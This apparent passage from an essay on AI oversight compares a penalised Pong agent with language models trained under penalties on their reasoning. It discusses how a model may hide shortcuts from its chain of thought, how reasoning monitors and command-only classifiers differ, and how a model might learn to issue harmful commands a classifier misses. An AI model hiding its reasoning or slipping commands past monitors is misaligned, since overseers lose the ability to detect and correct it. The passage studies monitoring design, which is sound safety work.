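The comparison fails in an important respect, because the penalty r* applies to the dangerous action itself. A Pong agent can't move its paddle into the forbidden zone without choosing "down", which the Blocker penalises. If a language model is penalised for its reasoning, however, it can leave a shortcut out of that reasoning and still take it. The Blocker also stops the Pong agent's dangerous moves, whether or not the agent learns from the penalty.

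Penalising the reasoning also makes it less reliable as evidence for the overseer. A language model writes the text that monitors examine, whereas an Atari agent can't control how the screen shows its moves. OpenAI's investigators use the reasoning, so they would miss more if training had taught the model to leave things out. Anthropic gives its classifier only the user's messages and the agent's commands, so that the agent can't argue its way past a block. The classifier can therefore stop a harmful command whatever the model has written about it, but it can't use the reasoning to recognise a bad plan behind commands that look harmless.

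A laboratory using r* with language models could penalise blocked commands without basing any of the reward on the model's reasoning. The model might still learn to issue harmful commands that the classifier misses, but its reasoning would be more likely to reveal them.
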